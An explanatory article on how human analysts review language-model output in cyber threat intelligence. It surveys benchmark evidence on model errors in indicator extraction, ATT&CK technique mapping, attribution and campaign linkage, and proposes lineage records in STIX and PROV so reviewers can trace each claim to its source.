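# Human review of AI-generated threat intelligence: dual review, explainability checklists and feedback tags

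## Threat intelligence and the points where models and reviewers enter

Threat intelligence is evidence-based information that organisations produce about attackers, their methods and their infrastructure to guide their defences. *Guide to Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (Johnson, Badger and colleagues, 2016), published by the US standards institute NIST, reserves the term for information that has been combined, analysed or enriched until it can support a decision, so a single line in a firewall log does not qualify.

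A company's own security team produces threat intelligence when it cleans up after a break-in and records the names and fingerprints of the files it found. Government response teams and industry sharing groups issue alerts, and security vendors publish long prose reports on intrusions they have investigated. System administrators load the details into detection tools, and managers use the broader picture to decide what to rebuild. In their guide, Johnson and colleagues repeat an industry slogan, that sharing allows "one organization's detection to become another's prevention". Sharing also spreads mistakes. They recommend that recipients confirm information before acting on it, and that they understand the risks of both using it and ignoring it.

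Much of the work in threat intelligence is reading. *CyberThreat-Eval* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports that analysts on Microsoft's threat intelligence team typically need several hours to analyse the incident in one article. Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, process the same article in seconds. Security teams therefore use them for entity extraction, which turns a report's text into structured items such as file hashes and malware names. Teams also increasingly use them to judge who was behind an intrusion and which incidents are related.

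### Indicators, techniques, actors and campaigns

An indicator is a concrete trace of malicious activity, such as a domain, an IP address or a file hash. A hash is a short string computed from a file's contents, and identical copies of a file have the same hash. Indicators are useful mainly because security tools can match them automatically, but they become outdated. Unit 42, the threat research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, warns in its attribution framework that IP addresses and domains can change quickly, while file hashes and attackers' habits generally last longer.

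The US non-profit MITRE catalogues those habits in ATT&CK, which gives each attacker behaviour a number. T1566.002, for example, is a targeted phishing message with a malicious link. The current version, dated 13 October in MITRE's *Updates* (2026), has 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques for enterprise systems alone. Matching "the attackers emailed a fake invoice" to an ATT&CK technique therefore means choosing among about 700 entries, many of them similar.

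Naming the people behind an intrusion takes longer. Unit 42 starts with an activity cluster, a set of events that look related. Suppose one bank receives a phishing email with a malicious file, another bank finds the same file on its machines, and a blog post ties the file to a suspected phishing operation. Analysts can group these events into a cluster without knowing who was responsible, provided they write down why they think the overlap is more than coincidence. Unit 42 may promote the cluster to a temporary threat group, usually after at least six months of observation, if its analysts are confident that a single actor is at work. It gives the group a proper name only when it has high confidence and strong evidence from several reliable sources.

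Other companies do the same from their own vantage points, so one actor collects many names. APT28, which investigators attribute to Russian military intelligence, has fifteen other names in MITRE's list, including Fancy Bear, Sofacy and Forest Blizzard. MITRE cautions that such aliases are not exact matches. APT30 and Naikon, for instance, share some characteristics but do not appear to be the same group. The boundaries between North Korean groups are even less clear. Some researchers report all of the state's hacking under the name Lazarus Group, while others track separate subgroups. Replacing one alias with another can therefore change the meaning of a sentence.

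MITRE defines a campaign as a grouping of intrusions over a specific period with common targets and objectives. Unit 42 calls activity a campaign only when its analysts have some understanding of what the attackers were after and how the pieces of activity fit together. A cluster needs only a few of those pieces, without the overall picture.

Threat intelligence produces two kinds of judgement. Campaign linkage is the judgement that separate incidents belong to the same operation. Attribution is a judgement about who carried out an intrusion, and ODNI's *Cyber Threats to Elections*, a glossary from the office that oversees the US intelligence agencies, extends it to whoever sponsored the operation. A team can link incidents without attributing them, and MITRE's catalogue includes several campaigns whose perpetrators nobody has identified.

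Analysts usually attach a confidence level to such judgements. The security company Sophos has published its definitions, which it adapted from the US intelligence scale, in Sophos' *Explanation of Confidence and Estimative Language*:

- High confidence requires consistent, high-quality reporting from multiple sources, few gaps and assumptions, and little potential for deception.
- Moderate confidence means that the information is plausible and credibly sourced, but that corroboration is too thin for anything higher. Some of the evidence may point another way.
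- Low confidence covers material that is fragmented, dated, poorly corroborated or from questionable sources.

Even a high-confidence judgement might be wrong, as Sophos points out. A confidence level roughly describes how good the evidence is, not how likely the conclusion is. The US intelligence standard, ICD 203, has separate phrases for likelihood, such as "very likely", and analysts must not put a confidence level and a likelihood phrase in the same sentence, according to Dark Reading's *How to Identify a Cyber Adversary*. Practitioners still argue over whether likelihood phrases suit attribution, since the event has already happened.

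### From a collected article to a released report

Chen and colleagues describe how Microsoft produces threat intelligence in enough detail to show who does each step. Their description covers only one company, but the order of the steps is probably similar elsewhere.

1. Collection. A crawler gathers articles. Nobody has judged anything yet.
2. Triage. The next decision is whether an article has enough substance to pursue, and how urgent it is. The priority score depends on the type of threat and on the target, with 1 the most urgent: a phishing campaign across a whole country scores 1, and one against a single company scores 2. Chen and colleagues tested models on both decisions. A rejected article leaves the line.
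3. Deep search. Starting from an accepted article, a model writes search queries and retrieves further material from public search engines and private databases. One model filters out irrelevant links, and another assesses what remains.
4. Drafting. A model writes the report: root cause, suspected actor, ATT&CK techniques, indicators, recommended defences. Search and drafting run side by side, and stop when more searching adds nothing of substance.
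5. Automated checks. Software compares the technical details with outside databases such as VirusTotal, which pools scan results for files and addresses. Each indicator in the draft then carries a note on the result.
6. Expert review. Analysts read the draft together with its citations and supporting evidence. They correct it, and can ask for further research.
7. Release. The finished report goes to customers.

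Models do most of the writing in steps 2 to 4, and people do their main checking in step 6. The automated checks in between help but do not settle every question. In a sample draft about attacks on Ivanti's remote-access devices, three of the four file hashes were marked as having no VirusTotal record. A missing record could mean a mistake or a new file, and a person has to find out which.

Because expert review comes late, an analyst may spot a wrong hash in the draft but will not see an article that a model discarded at triage, or a link that a filter dropped, without looking for it. Human reviewers can also miss facts that a model's draft includes. One of Microsoft's reviewers remarked that a draft mentioned something they had missed after reading several articles themselves: many MikroTik routers had shipped with an administrator account and a blank password, which the attackers exploited.

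These drafts can also mislead reviewers by giving each ATT&CK technique a confidence label, "High" or "Medium", with a one-line justification. The labels look like an analyst's confidence levels, but a model generated them, and a reviewer has no reason to assume that they meet conditions like the ones Sophos sets.

Attribution can go through a further human review. At Unit 42, a small review board with members from several research teams discusses the evidence before a cluster becomes a temporary group or a group receives a name. This is Unit 42's documented practice for attribution in general and was not designed specifically for model output.

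Meng, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Vulnerabilities of LLM-Assisted Cyber Threat Intelligence*, instead divide the work by purpose: putting raw observations in context, attribution, prediction and mitigation. In their example, a healthcare network detects suspicious traffic to domains associated with the QakBot malware. The security team looks up earlier reports, connects the infrastructure to a group called TA577, predicts from that group's history that ransomware will follow, and then writes detection rules and decides which servers to patch first. A mistake in the attribution therefore affects the patching decisions. Microsoft's process ends at publication, so its customers do the prediction and mitigation without having seen the original evidence.

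### The reviewer's devices and automation bias

"Expert review" can mean anything from a glance to a fresh investigation, but three practices make it more definite. Dual review requires two analysts to approve an output before release. An explainability checklist is a fixed list of questions about an output's evidence and reasoning that must be answered before approval. A feedback tag records a reviewer's verdict on an output (correct, partial or false) and the reason for it. All three depend on data lineage, the recorded path from a claim back through each processing step to the original data, because without it a reviewer can judge little more than whether a claim sounds right.

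These devices have to overcome automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking or to miss what it did not flag. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*, drawing on CNN's reporting, describes the first kind of error: a US military analyst passed on a chatbot's false conclusion about the ship's cargo without detecting the mistake. The second kind is easier to forget, and it includes missing an article that the model discarded at triage.

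### An invented case: three claims from one model

The following case is an invention, though each of its mistakes has a real counterpart. A company's security team gives a model two documents, a vendor's report on a series of intrusions and the team's own record of a recent incident. The model returns three claims:

- (a) A certain forty-character string is the hash of a malicious file.
- (b) Actor A did this.
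- (c) This incident belongs to campaign C.

None of them holds up.

The string in claim (a) is really a software commit ID, the label that a version-control system gives to one saved change in a program's code. In Git, the most common such system, commit IDs usually have the same length and alphabet as SHA-1 file hashes, so a reviewer needs the surrounding text to spot the mistake. Chen and colleagues show a model making this error with a real article. The resulting block is useless because the team's tools now search for a file that does not exist. The error is minor compared with others, but the team may believe it has protection that it lacks, and if it shares the entry, other organisations will load it too. Johnson and colleagues recommend that sharing schemes include a way to retract incorrect submissions, which helps once somebody has noticed the error.

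Claim (b) loses a qualification. The vendor wrote only that the activity overlaps with A's. Overlap might mean the same people are responsible, but it might also come from a tool that many groups use or from deliberate imitation. *Threat Attribution Framework*, from the security vendor TrendAI, treats planted false flags and reused infrastructure as things to expect. If the qualification is lost, defenders hunt for A's usual tools and guard whatever A usually steals, while the actual intruder may want something else. Unit 42 names misplaced security priorities as a consequence of wrong associations.

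A Microsoft reviewer praised a draft on the Ivanti attacks for conveying that they could be attributed to a group called Silk Typhoon with only medium confidence. Another draft, on the EAGERBEE malware, also involved a suspected but unconfirmed overlap, and its reviewer complained that it included too much material.

Claim (c) rests on a single IP address that appears in both the incident record and the vendor's account of campaign C. The address belongs to shared hosting, where a company rents out one server to many unrelated customers. Unit 42 rates the credibility of each piece of evidence from 1 (confirmed) to 5 (improbable), with 6 for evidence it cannot judge. An IP address starts at 4, "Doubtfully True", because one address can host many unrelated services. Analysts can raise the rating if they have firmer evidence, such as malware from an active case that has the address in its configuration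 and is communicating with it.

Suppose public reporting already blames campaign C on a particular government. If the team publishes claim (c), it accuses that government of an intrusion, with a rented server as its evidence. A false public accusation is the most serious of the three outcomes, and a correction may not reach everyone who read the original. Even a correct accusation is risky because, as Unit 42 notes, destructive attackers might retaliate against whoever names them.

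Human analysts have declined to attribute a campaign on much the same evidence. Operation Spalax targeted Colombian government bodies and companies. The researchers who investigated it found that it shared indicators and some infrastructure with earlier campaigns, at least one of which others had attributed to the group APT-C-36. They also found enough differences to report Spalax as separate, unattributed activity, and MITRE lists it that way.

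## Errors that models make in extraction, attribution and campaign linking

A reviewer could catch all three mistakes in the invented case, but would have to look in a different place for each: the text around the string, the vendor's own wording, and outside records on the IP address. Other model errors divide in much the same way:

| Output | Typical error | What a reviewer needs in order to see it |
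|---|---|---|
| Indicator | A string that is not an indicator, or one with a wrong character | The source text around the string |
| Indicator | A real address that has since changed hands | Current outside records |
| ATT&CK technique | A number paired with the wrong name | MITRE's catalogue |
| ATT&CK technique | A behaviour that the report never describes | The source passage |
| Actor name | Two related groups merged into one | Alias lists and the reports behind them |
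| Attribution | "Overlaps with" turned into "is" | The source's exact wording |
| Campaign linkage | Shared hosting or a common tool taken as proof | Outside data on who else uses it |
| Any | An omission | The whole source, or the pile of rejected articles |

A reviewer can spot a few errors from the draft alone. A SHA-256 hash has sixty-four characters, so a forty-character one is wrong regardless of the source, and a draft that blames different actors in different paragraphs needs attention. Most errors look plausible, though, so the reviewer has to check material outside the draft to find them.

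### Precision, recall and calibration error

Researchers score extraction by precision and recall. Precision is the share of returned items that are correct (true positives divided by true positives plus false positives). Recall is the share of items in the source that the model found (true positives divided by true positives plus false negatives).

Suppose a report contains ten real indicators, and a model returns eight strings, six of them real. Its precision is 6/8, or 0.75, and its recall is 6/10, or 0.60. Some studies combine the two into an F1 score, their harmonic mean, which here is 0.67. The reviewer can find the two wrong strings by checking the model's list, but finding the four missing indicators means reading the report again, which is the work the model was supposed to save.

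Expected calibration error measures how far a model's confidence is from its success rate. Researchers group the answers by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and the share of correct answers in each group, and average the gaps, weighting each group by its size. The error is zero when confidence matches accuracy in every group. Suppose a model names an actor in 100 reports. In 60 of them its confidence is 0.95 and it is right 45 times, or 75 per cent, a gap of 0.20. In the other 40 its confidence is 0.60 and it is right 22 times, or 55 per cent, a gap of 0.05. The expected calibration error is 0.6 × 0.20 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.14.

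### Triage and indicators

Chen and colleagues built their benchmark, CyberThreat-Eval, from the daily work of Microsoft's analysts and published it in March 2026. Experts scored 488 articles for triage, labelled 1,310 indicators and 1,565 ATT&CK techniques, and chose 412 articles to test the models' written accounts of the actor and the root cause. The models, all old by now, were GPT-4o, o3-mini, and versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini that Microsoft had fine-tuned (trained further) on its own security data.

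At triage the models rarely discarded an article that the analysts wanted, with recall between 0.91 and 1.00. Precision was only 0.27 to 0.40, so the analysts would have rejected most of the articles the models accepted. Accepting too many articles is probably better than accepting too few, but it takes more of the analysts' time. The models' priority scores matched the analysts' in 55 to 60 per cent of cases.

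Indicator precision ranged from 0.69 for the fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini to 0.88 for the fine-tuned GPT-4o. Plain GPT-4o reached 0.82, so more than one in six of the strings it extracted was wrong. Microsoft's production system, which checks strings against outside databases, gained only two to five percentage points over the same models used alone. The main results do not include recall for indicators, so they do not show how many the models missed.

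Vasan, Benkraouda and colleagues (2026) did count omissions in *A SoK for SoCs*. They tested much newer models, namely Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and GLM 5.2, the last of which has published weights, so an organisation can run it on its own hardware. The task was harder than reading an article, because the models received raw logs from 45 runs of malware in a sandbox, an isolated machine that records what a program does. Two analysts had labelled 1,472 malicious files, registry keys and other traces in those logs.

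| Model | Correct | Wrong | Missed | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 365 | 105 | 1,107 | 0.78 | 0.25 |
| GPT-5.5 | 363 | 145 | 1,109 | 0.71 | 0.25 |
| GLM 5.2 | 461 | 451 | 1,011 | 0.51 | 0.31 |

A reviewer who checked only Claude's list would find about three-quarters of its entries correct, but would not learn that it had missed three-quarters of the indicators. Models probably miss far less in published articles, because the writers have already picked out the indicators worth reporting.

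Vasan and colleagues argue that a false indicator does more harm than a missed one. Recipients load shared indicators into blocklists, so one benign value raises false alarms in every organisation that uses the list, while missing a value loses one chance of detection. The models did well by that standard. By comparison, a simple rule that reports everything the malware created or modified found all 1,472 indicators but added 2,115 false ones.

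The models mostly judged values by how they looked. They reported suspicious-looking names and missed ordinary-looking ones, such as files that the malware had altered in the folders of legitimate software. *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (2026), which concerns system logs rather than threat reports, describes the same pattern. In 18 of the 19 false alarms shared by four or more models, the models relied heavily on the names of files, tasks and other objects. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro treated a scheduled task called "clear_logs" as the most incriminating evidence. An administrator might well give that name to a routine clean-up job, and a reviewer who also judges by names will probably agree with the model.

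### Wrong and missing ATT&CK techniques

Models are much less accurate at identifying techniques than indicators. In the tests by Chen and colleagues, precision for techniques ranged from 0.18 to 0.35 and recall from 0.14 to 0.23. More than 70% of the techniques GPT-4o returned were wrong, and it missed more than 75% of those the experts had labelled. Fine-tuning it on security data lowered both its precision and its recall.

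Some of these mistakes are easy to catch by looking up the technique number. For example, one model labelled T1556.004 "Bypass User Account Control", but MITRE uses that number for tampering with the login process on network devices.

Reviewers take longer to catch a technique that exists and has the right name but does not appear in the report. *MEVINCE* (She, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examines one vendor report on a worm called njRAT. A model with a plain instruction found five of the report's 21 techniques and added three false ones. A more elaborate system, which first turned the report into a graph of related entities, inferred that the malware had come in a phishing attachment, although the report states that nobody knows how it arrived. The system also inferred that the attackers had compressed the stolen data, although the sentence it relied on mentions only sending the data.

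Omissions often involved evidence that means little by itself. For example, the njRAT report mentions that the malware contacts a domain over port 1177. ATT&CK has an entry for non-standard ports, but to apply it, the model must infer that the attackers use this connection to control the machine.

Giving GPT-4o ATT&CK's own descriptions raised its recall on 55 reports from 0.19 to 0.42, but precision stayed at about 0.2, and on the njRAT report the false techniques rose from three to twelve. The model seems to take a good match with a technique's description as evidence that the attackers used that technique. The system that She and colleagues built accepts a technique only if it can point to supporting evidence in the report. Its precision was 0.38 and its recall was 0.30, so most of the techniques it accepted still did not match the labels.

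Those results are for GPT-4o. In *ARBITRA*, Jin and Shin (2026) tested GPT-5.5 on whole reports from two public test sets. On the 31 reports from TRAM2, its recall was 0.56, compared with 0.32 for GPT-4o-mini, but its precision was only slightly higher, at 0.34 compared with 0.32. On the 34 documents from AnnoCTR, both precision and recall were about 0.65. GPT-5.5's counts on the sandbox logs of Vasan and colleagues give a precision of 0.66 and a recall of 0.79.

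Between a third and two-thirds of the techniques that GPT-5.5 returns are therefore correct, depending on the test. The labels probably explain part of this spread. TRAM2 covers only 50 techniques, and the AnnoCTR scoring ignores sub-techniques, which makes that test easier. She and colleagues also caution that the labels on their reports may omit behaviours, so a correct answer could count as a mistake. Newer, stronger models than GPT-5.5 may do better.

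Jin and Shin's system got the highest precision on TRAM2, 0.72, by having models check one another's output. Three fine-tuned models extract techniques from each report separately. The system accepts any technique that all three extract, and the models generate arguments for and against the rest. More than a quarter of the techniques it reported were still wrong. On AnnoCTR, where 15.5 per cent of the techniques in the test documents never appeared in the training data, the system's recall fell to 0.48, well below GPT-5.5's.

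All three models that Vasan and colleagues tested missed masquerading, in which malware poses as something legitimate, although analysts had labelled it in 21 of the 45 logs. For ten techniques, every model both missed real cases and reported false ones. The models can evidently describe these techniques but misjudge whether the evidence in a particular case is enough, so a reviewer learns little from a correct description.

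### Actors, hedges and campaign links

Models explain how an attack worked more accurately than they describe who did it. In the study by Chen and colleagues, GPT-4o's root-cause explanations averaged 3.5 for accuracy on a five-point scale, while its actor profiles averaged 1.5. The averages for o3-mini were 4.6 and 3.7. The profiles scored even lower for sourcing, with no model averaging above 3.0.

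Another model did this grading. After two rounds of adjustment on about 100 articles, its judgements agreed with experts' more than 95 per cent of the time. The profile scores for o3-mini and the fine-tuned GPT-4o are within 0.001 of each other on all six criteria. This looks like a copying error, so it is safer not to compare those two. The gap between actors and root causes appears for every model.

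The profiles were often accurate but lacked detail. One draft described WIRTE as a group linked to Hamas but included little else, although the experts expected it to cover the group's usual targets, methods and history. Readers who don't already know the group may miss gaps that a specialist will see at once.

Naming the actor in a report is one of the easier tasks. *Large Language Models Are Unreliable for Cyber Threat Intelligence* (Mezzi, Massacci and Tuma, 2025) tested GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Mistral Large 2 on 350 reports about 86 hacking groups, and precision and recall for the actor's name were 0.87 to 0.89. The models did worse without the report, identifying a group's country of origin 70 to 78 per cent of the time when given only its name and a short description. A draft that adds background from the model's memory is therefore less reliable than one that sticks to its sources,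 and reviewers can't tell the two kinds of sentence apart just by reading the draft.

Meng and colleagues tested fifteen models on attribution and related tasks, GPT-5 being the strongest on most of them:

| Task | GPT-5's score |
|---|---|
| Linking activity to the right actor | 0.89 (accuracy) |
| Campaign attribution | 0.71 (accuracy) |
| Recognising reused infrastructure | 0.68 (F1) |
| Detecting false flags | 0.68 (F1) |

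Some of the test tasks were adapted from multiple-choice questions, so a live case may well be harder. The models were better at naming an actor than at making the judgements that would justify the name. The scores also do not measure whether a model kept a source's hedges. If a vendor wrote "possibly APT28" and the model returned "APT28", a test that compares names would count the answer as correct, so the reviewer has to compare the model's wording with the source's.

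Vendors sometimes use different names for the same malware family, such as PlugX and Korplug. Meng and colleagues found that these conflicts rarely changed which actor a model named, because the shared infrastructure and methods still indicated the same actor. But merging similar but separate groups, such as APT30 and Naikon, would change the conclusion. Meng and colleagues propose making the model determine, before it combines two claims, whether the names refer to the same entity or only to related ones.

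Newer models still make too many false links. Vasan and colleagues gave three models an analyst's finished findings on four intrusions and had them link each piece of software to its file hashes and to the techniques it was used for. Claude Opus 4.8 made 48 links and found 34 of the 38 correct ones. GPT-5.5 and GLM 5.2 both found all 38, but made 67 and 73 links respectively. Linking objects within one intrusion should be easier than deciding whether separate incidents belong together. Every file the models produced was valid in STIX, the standard format for exchanging threat intelligence, so a format check would not have caught any of the false links.

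### Long reports, repeated prompts and misplaced confidence

Mezzi and colleagues suspected that earlier studies had overstated models' performance by testing them on short texts. One such study reported a precision of 0.88 on paragraphs averaging 106 words. Mezzi and colleagues tested models on 350 full reports, which averaged 3,009 words, with the longest at 21,569. Precision on these reports averaged 0.76.

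This comparison covers studies that used different models and tasks, so it does not isolate the effect of length. Length could still plausibly cause errors, because a full report on one group's campaign also mentions other groups that used the same methods and earlier campaigns by the same group. Mezzi and colleagues show a model extracting everything correctly from one paragraph, then returning extra actors and dates when given the whole report. Reports can also seem to contradict themselves. One about the group APT37 describes phishing links in one place and an unknown method of entry in another, and only the context shows which statement applies to the campaign in question.

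Precision was 0.67 to 0.72 for CVEs, the public identifiers of software vulnerabilities, and 0.53 to 0.68 for the method of entry. Putting worked examples in the prompt raised CVE precision slightly but lowered the scores for actors. Fine-tuning improved Gemini's results for the method of entry considerably but cut GPT-4o's score for actor names from 0.87 to 0.68. A security team therefore can't assume that training a model on the team's own reports will make it more accurate.

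Mezzi and colleagues also ran each prompt ten times, with settings meant to make the answers as repeatable as possible. They worry that an analyst could ask the same question twice and get two different vulnerabilities to patch. The evidence for such inconsistency is weaker than the paper's title suggests, since the intervals around the average scores were at most 0.02 wide for extraction and 0.06 for answers from memory. But a stable average can hide changes in individual answers if equal numbers become right and wrong. A reviewer could still rerun an important prompt and treat a changed answer as a warning, though an unchanged answer is only weak evidence that it is correct, because a model can repeat the same mistake.

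The calibration results are more worrying, though they cover only GPT-4o. Its confidence was calculated from the probabilities it assigned to the words of each answer. For extraction, the expected calibration error was 0.16 for actors, 0.25 for campaigns and 0.28 for CVEs. After fine-tuning, the error for campaigns rose to 0.48. When the fine-tuned model had to list from memory the CVEs that a group had exploited, the error was 0.91, which means the model was almost certain of answers that were nearly always wrong.

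These probabilities are different from the "High" and "Medium" labels in Microsoft's drafts, which a model writes as text, so the figures may not apply to those labels. The figures are still evidence against publishing the answers a model is confident in and sending reviewers only the doubtful ones. With GPT-4o, that approach would have published many wrong actors and campaigns without human review.

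### Three causes of failure

Meng and colleagues argue that many of these errors occur because threat intelligence is scattered, changes quickly and often conflicts. They sort the failures into three types. The percentages below are shares of all their test cases for general-purpose models, and one case can show several types.

**Spurious correlation (20 per cent).** The model treats things that appear together as if they were connected. When a threat report cited PrintNightmare, a printer flaw listed in one of Microsoft's monthly security bulletins, GPT-5 concluded that the attackers had also exploited every other vulnerability in that bulletin. In another case, a model attributed suspicious traffic on a bank's network to QakBot because the indicators looked similar, but the infrastructure belonged to different malware, IcedID. A reviewer can catch the PrintNightmare error by asking for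 the sentence that supports each vulnerability, but catching the QakBot error requires outside data on who else uses such infrastructure.

**Contradictory knowledge (36 per cent).** Sources disagree, or an old report conflicts with a newer one, and the model relies on the wrong one or mixes them. After the 2023 attacks on the file-transfer software MOVEit, a model attributed them to the group Silence because early evidence featured the downloader Truebot. Later evidence pointed only to the group Cl0p. A reviewer who had only the early reports would have had little reason to object.

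**Weak generalisation to new threats (34 per cent).** Models rely on familiar patterns even after attackers have changed their methods. For one Outlook vulnerability, a model's advice assumed that the attackers would use Cobalt Strike, a common intrusion tool, when they had already switched to newer BumbleBee loaders. Models built for security work relied on memorised patterns in 18 per cent of cases, compared with 3 per cent for general models.

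The published percentages are best read as approximate because they are not entirely consistent. For the specialised models, one subtype of spurious correlation accounts for 17.67 per cent of cases, but the whole category accounts for only 11.64 per cent, which is impossible if both are shares of the same total.

People did part of the labelling at each of three stages. First, to find the failures, software scored how closely each answer resembled a reference text and sorted the answers into bands. People labelled a few answers in each band to set the pass and fail ranges, and read the borderline cases, which were less than 1.5 per cent of the total. Second, to define the categories, people read a random sample of failures and drew up a list. A model sorted the remaining failures, and people examined those it marked "other", adding categories until they found no new ones. Third, to assign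 the final labels, four models each voted twice, the second time with access to one another's first votes. People decided every case in which the models disagreed or a model changed its vote, which was less than 1.8 per cent.

The resulting mix of categories was close to that of full human annotation, with 22.33 per cent conflicting reports, for example, against 22.29 per cent. But two sets of labels can have the same totals and still disagree about individual cases. No person reviewed the cases on which all four models agreed both times, so reviewers would have missed any error the models shared. The initial scoring also relied on resemblance to a reference, which is a crude test of quality. In a pilot by Chen and colleagues, a sparse summary outscored a detailed one that analysts preferred.

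### What the tested defences achieved

Meng and colleagues tested a defence that reruns the question after changing details that should not matter, such as the date of a report or the victim's industry. If the named actor changes, the original answer probably rested on the wrong evidence. The final answer is a weighted vote across the altered versions. This raised GPT-5's score for detecting false flags from 0.68 to 0.77 and its accuracy on campaign attribution from 0.71 to 0.76. GPT-5 was already good at naming the actor, and improved there by only two points. However, dates sometimes do matter. An address that one group rented in March may belong to someone else by June, and a check that treats the date as irrelevant could reward a model for ignoring this.

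They also tried remedies specific to each kind of failure. Some change what the model reads: recent and corroborated reports come first, each claim carries its source and date, and conflicting accounts arrive in separate bundles. Others restrict how it reasons. It must quote a passage for every actor it names, for instance, and must ask whether an indicator is distinctive or in common use. With both kinds in place, the failure rates for general-purpose models fell as follows:

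| Failure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicting reports | 25.4% | 4.2% |
| Old evidence against new | 17.5% | 2.6% |
| Incidental details taken as causes | 13.6% | 3.1% |
| Unfamiliar patterns in new threats | 22.3% | 7.9% |
| Bias towards familiar regions and actors | 22.7% | 9.6% |

Better reading material helped most with outdated evidence, and the reasoning rules helped most with incidental details. The improvements are large, but the team that reported them also defined the categories. Several of the rules also have the model lower its confidence or decline to answer, so part of the improvement may reflect fewer firm answers. That could still be worthwhile for a security team if someone follows up on the questions the model leaves open.

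New threats remained among the hardest cases, and the specialised models still failed on 11 per cent of unfamiliar patterns. Human reviewers also struggle with new threats, because they usually check a claim by looking it up, and in the first days of an attack there may be nothing to find.

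## Tracing each claim to the data behind it

A reviewer can look up a claim quickly if its source is attached. Under a lineage requirement, every model-generated claim in a report must include a reference to the data behind it and to every processing step in between. For a domain name, the reference points to the sentence or log line where the domain appears. For an inference, such as the name of a threat actor, it points to each piece of evidence the inference depends on. If a claim lacks this record, the reviewer can send it back without proving it wrong.

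The software that runs the model should write the record as it works. A model asked to name its sources afterwards will usually name some, but not necessarily the ones it used. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) cites research by van Dort and Heuss on a model that answers from retrieved documents. They found that the model's decision to attach a citation was separable from whether the cited passage was the source of the statement.

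### What a lineage record contains

Seven fields are enough for most claims. No single standard prescribes this set, which combines rules for US intelligence agencies with practitioners' recommendations.

| Field | What goes in it |
|---|---|
| Claim | One statement, small enough to be true or false by itself |
| Source | Publisher, title, date and location, plus a saved copy |
| Exact passage or log line | The words themselves, with a page or line number |
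| Retrieval time | When the software fetched the source, since addresses change hands and vendors revise their posts |
| Model and prompt version | The model's name and version, the full prompt and the settings |
| Transformation steps | Every conversion, translation, summary or merger between source and claim |
| Quoted or inferred | Whether the source states the claim or the model concluded it |

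The transformation steps matter because a claim can be right at one step and wrong at the next. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) examines research systems in which one model plans, others gather notes and another writes the report. Human annotators compare each sentence of the report with the intermediate notes to find where a mistake arose. Each set of notes numbers its references separately, so reference 3 can mean a different source in each set. A model that mixes up these numbers when merging the notes can attach a real source to the wrong sentence. A team that kept only the finished report could see the wrong citation but not the step that caused it.

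The record should include the model and prompt because the same model can give quite different results with another prompt or other settings, as Pangea Research points out in a guide to US sourcing rules. Wendiggensen and Palm raised the same problem for threat intelligence in *Auto-Poking The Bear*, a talk at the 2025 LABScon security conference. Analysts may trust their own AI-assisted process, but they have little reason to trust another researcher's prompts unless they can see them.

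*Analytic Tradecraft Standards in an Age of AI* (McMahon, 2024) explains the last field with a surveillance report that a suspect drove through stop lights and went the wrong way up a one-way street. A tool that summarises this as "evasive" driving has added a judgement. McMahon, a US government intelligence analyst, would have the tool quote the observed facts exactly, keep its characterisation separate, and cite a source for why such driving suggests evasion. In a security log, the observed fact might be that "the machine sent 2 gigabytes to an outside server", and the characterisation that "the attackers stole the customer database".

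### Carrying the record in STIX and PROV

Threat intelligence teams already exchange data in STIX, so it is the obvious place to record lineage. A STIX file contains objects, such as indicators and actors, and the relationships between them. STIX can hold some of the seven fields, and PROV, a general model for describing where data came from, can hold most of the others. PROV, which the web standards body W3C published in 2013, has three basic elements: entities (things such as documents and claims), activities (such as an extraction run) and agents (the people or software responsible).

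| Field | STIX 2.1 | PROV |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | An object, or a relationship between two objects | An entity |
| Source | An external reference, with a web address and a hash of the page's contents | An entity that the claim derives from |
| Exact passage | Free text only | An entity of its own, with the location as a custom attribute |
| Retrieval time | No standard field; "created" dates the STIX object | The time of the retrieval activity |
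| Model and prompt | The creator can be a "system", but version and prompt need custom fields | A software agent, with the prompt as its plan |
| Transformation steps | A "derived-from" link that does not describe the step | A chain of activities |
| Quoted or inferred | No standard field | "wasQuotedFrom" for quotations, "wasDerivedFrom" for derivations in general |

STIX attaches an external reference to a whole object, so if an indicator includes a hash, a description and a start date, a reader cannot tell which of them the cited page supports. Hedged claims are also hard to express. STIX has an "attributed-to" relationship for linking a campaign to an actor and a vague "related-to" for almost anything, but no standard relationship for "overlaps with". A model limited to the standard labels may record a vendor's tentative link as an attribution. STIX allows custom relationships and extra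 fields, but other organisations' tools may ignore them.

A team can use both formats by giving each STIX object an entry in a PROV record under the same identifier. It might then share the STIX file and keep the PROV record internal, since prompts and log lines can reveal a good deal about the team's network. Neither format shows whether the passage supports the claim, and a PROV record can correctly describe every step of a faulty inference.

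### Checks that software can run first

Software can test parts of the record before a person opens it, and it makes sense to start with the simplest test, whether the source exists. This is easy for an article that the team has fetched and saved, but harder when the model supplied the reference from memory. *GhostCite* (2026) reports a test from scholarly publishing in which 13 models with web search judged 100 references, half of them invalid. Their average accuracy was 38 per cent, worse than guessing. The best model reached 56 per cent; it caught all 50 invalid references but also rejected 44 of the 50 valid ones.

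Conventional lookups can also fail. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026), an automated check agreed with human labels on only 46 per cent of a sample, partly because it could not distinguish nonexistent sources from those missing from its databases. The system should therefore show reviewers a "not found" result as unresolved. *CiteAudit* (2026) guards against the opposite mistake with a rule that a citation repeated in an unrelated paper's bibliography does not prove that the cited work exists. Reviewers should be equally suspicious of a vendor report that they can find only as a mention in other people's posts.

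Next, the software can search the passage for the indicator using plain text matching. Authors often write "hxxp" for "http" and put brackets around the dots in an address to prevent accidental clicks, and the software has to undo this first. A match shows that the model copied the string correctly. A single wrong character in a hash, which few people would notice by eye, makes the match fail.

The match does not show what the string is, so the software then looks it up in an outside database. If VirusTotal holds a file with that hash, the string is a file hash. The software checks vulnerability numbers the same way in the US National Vulnerability Database. A missing record proves little, as with the Ivanti draft described earlier. A positive record can also prove less than it seems to, because complaints about an address do not connect it to this particular intrusion.

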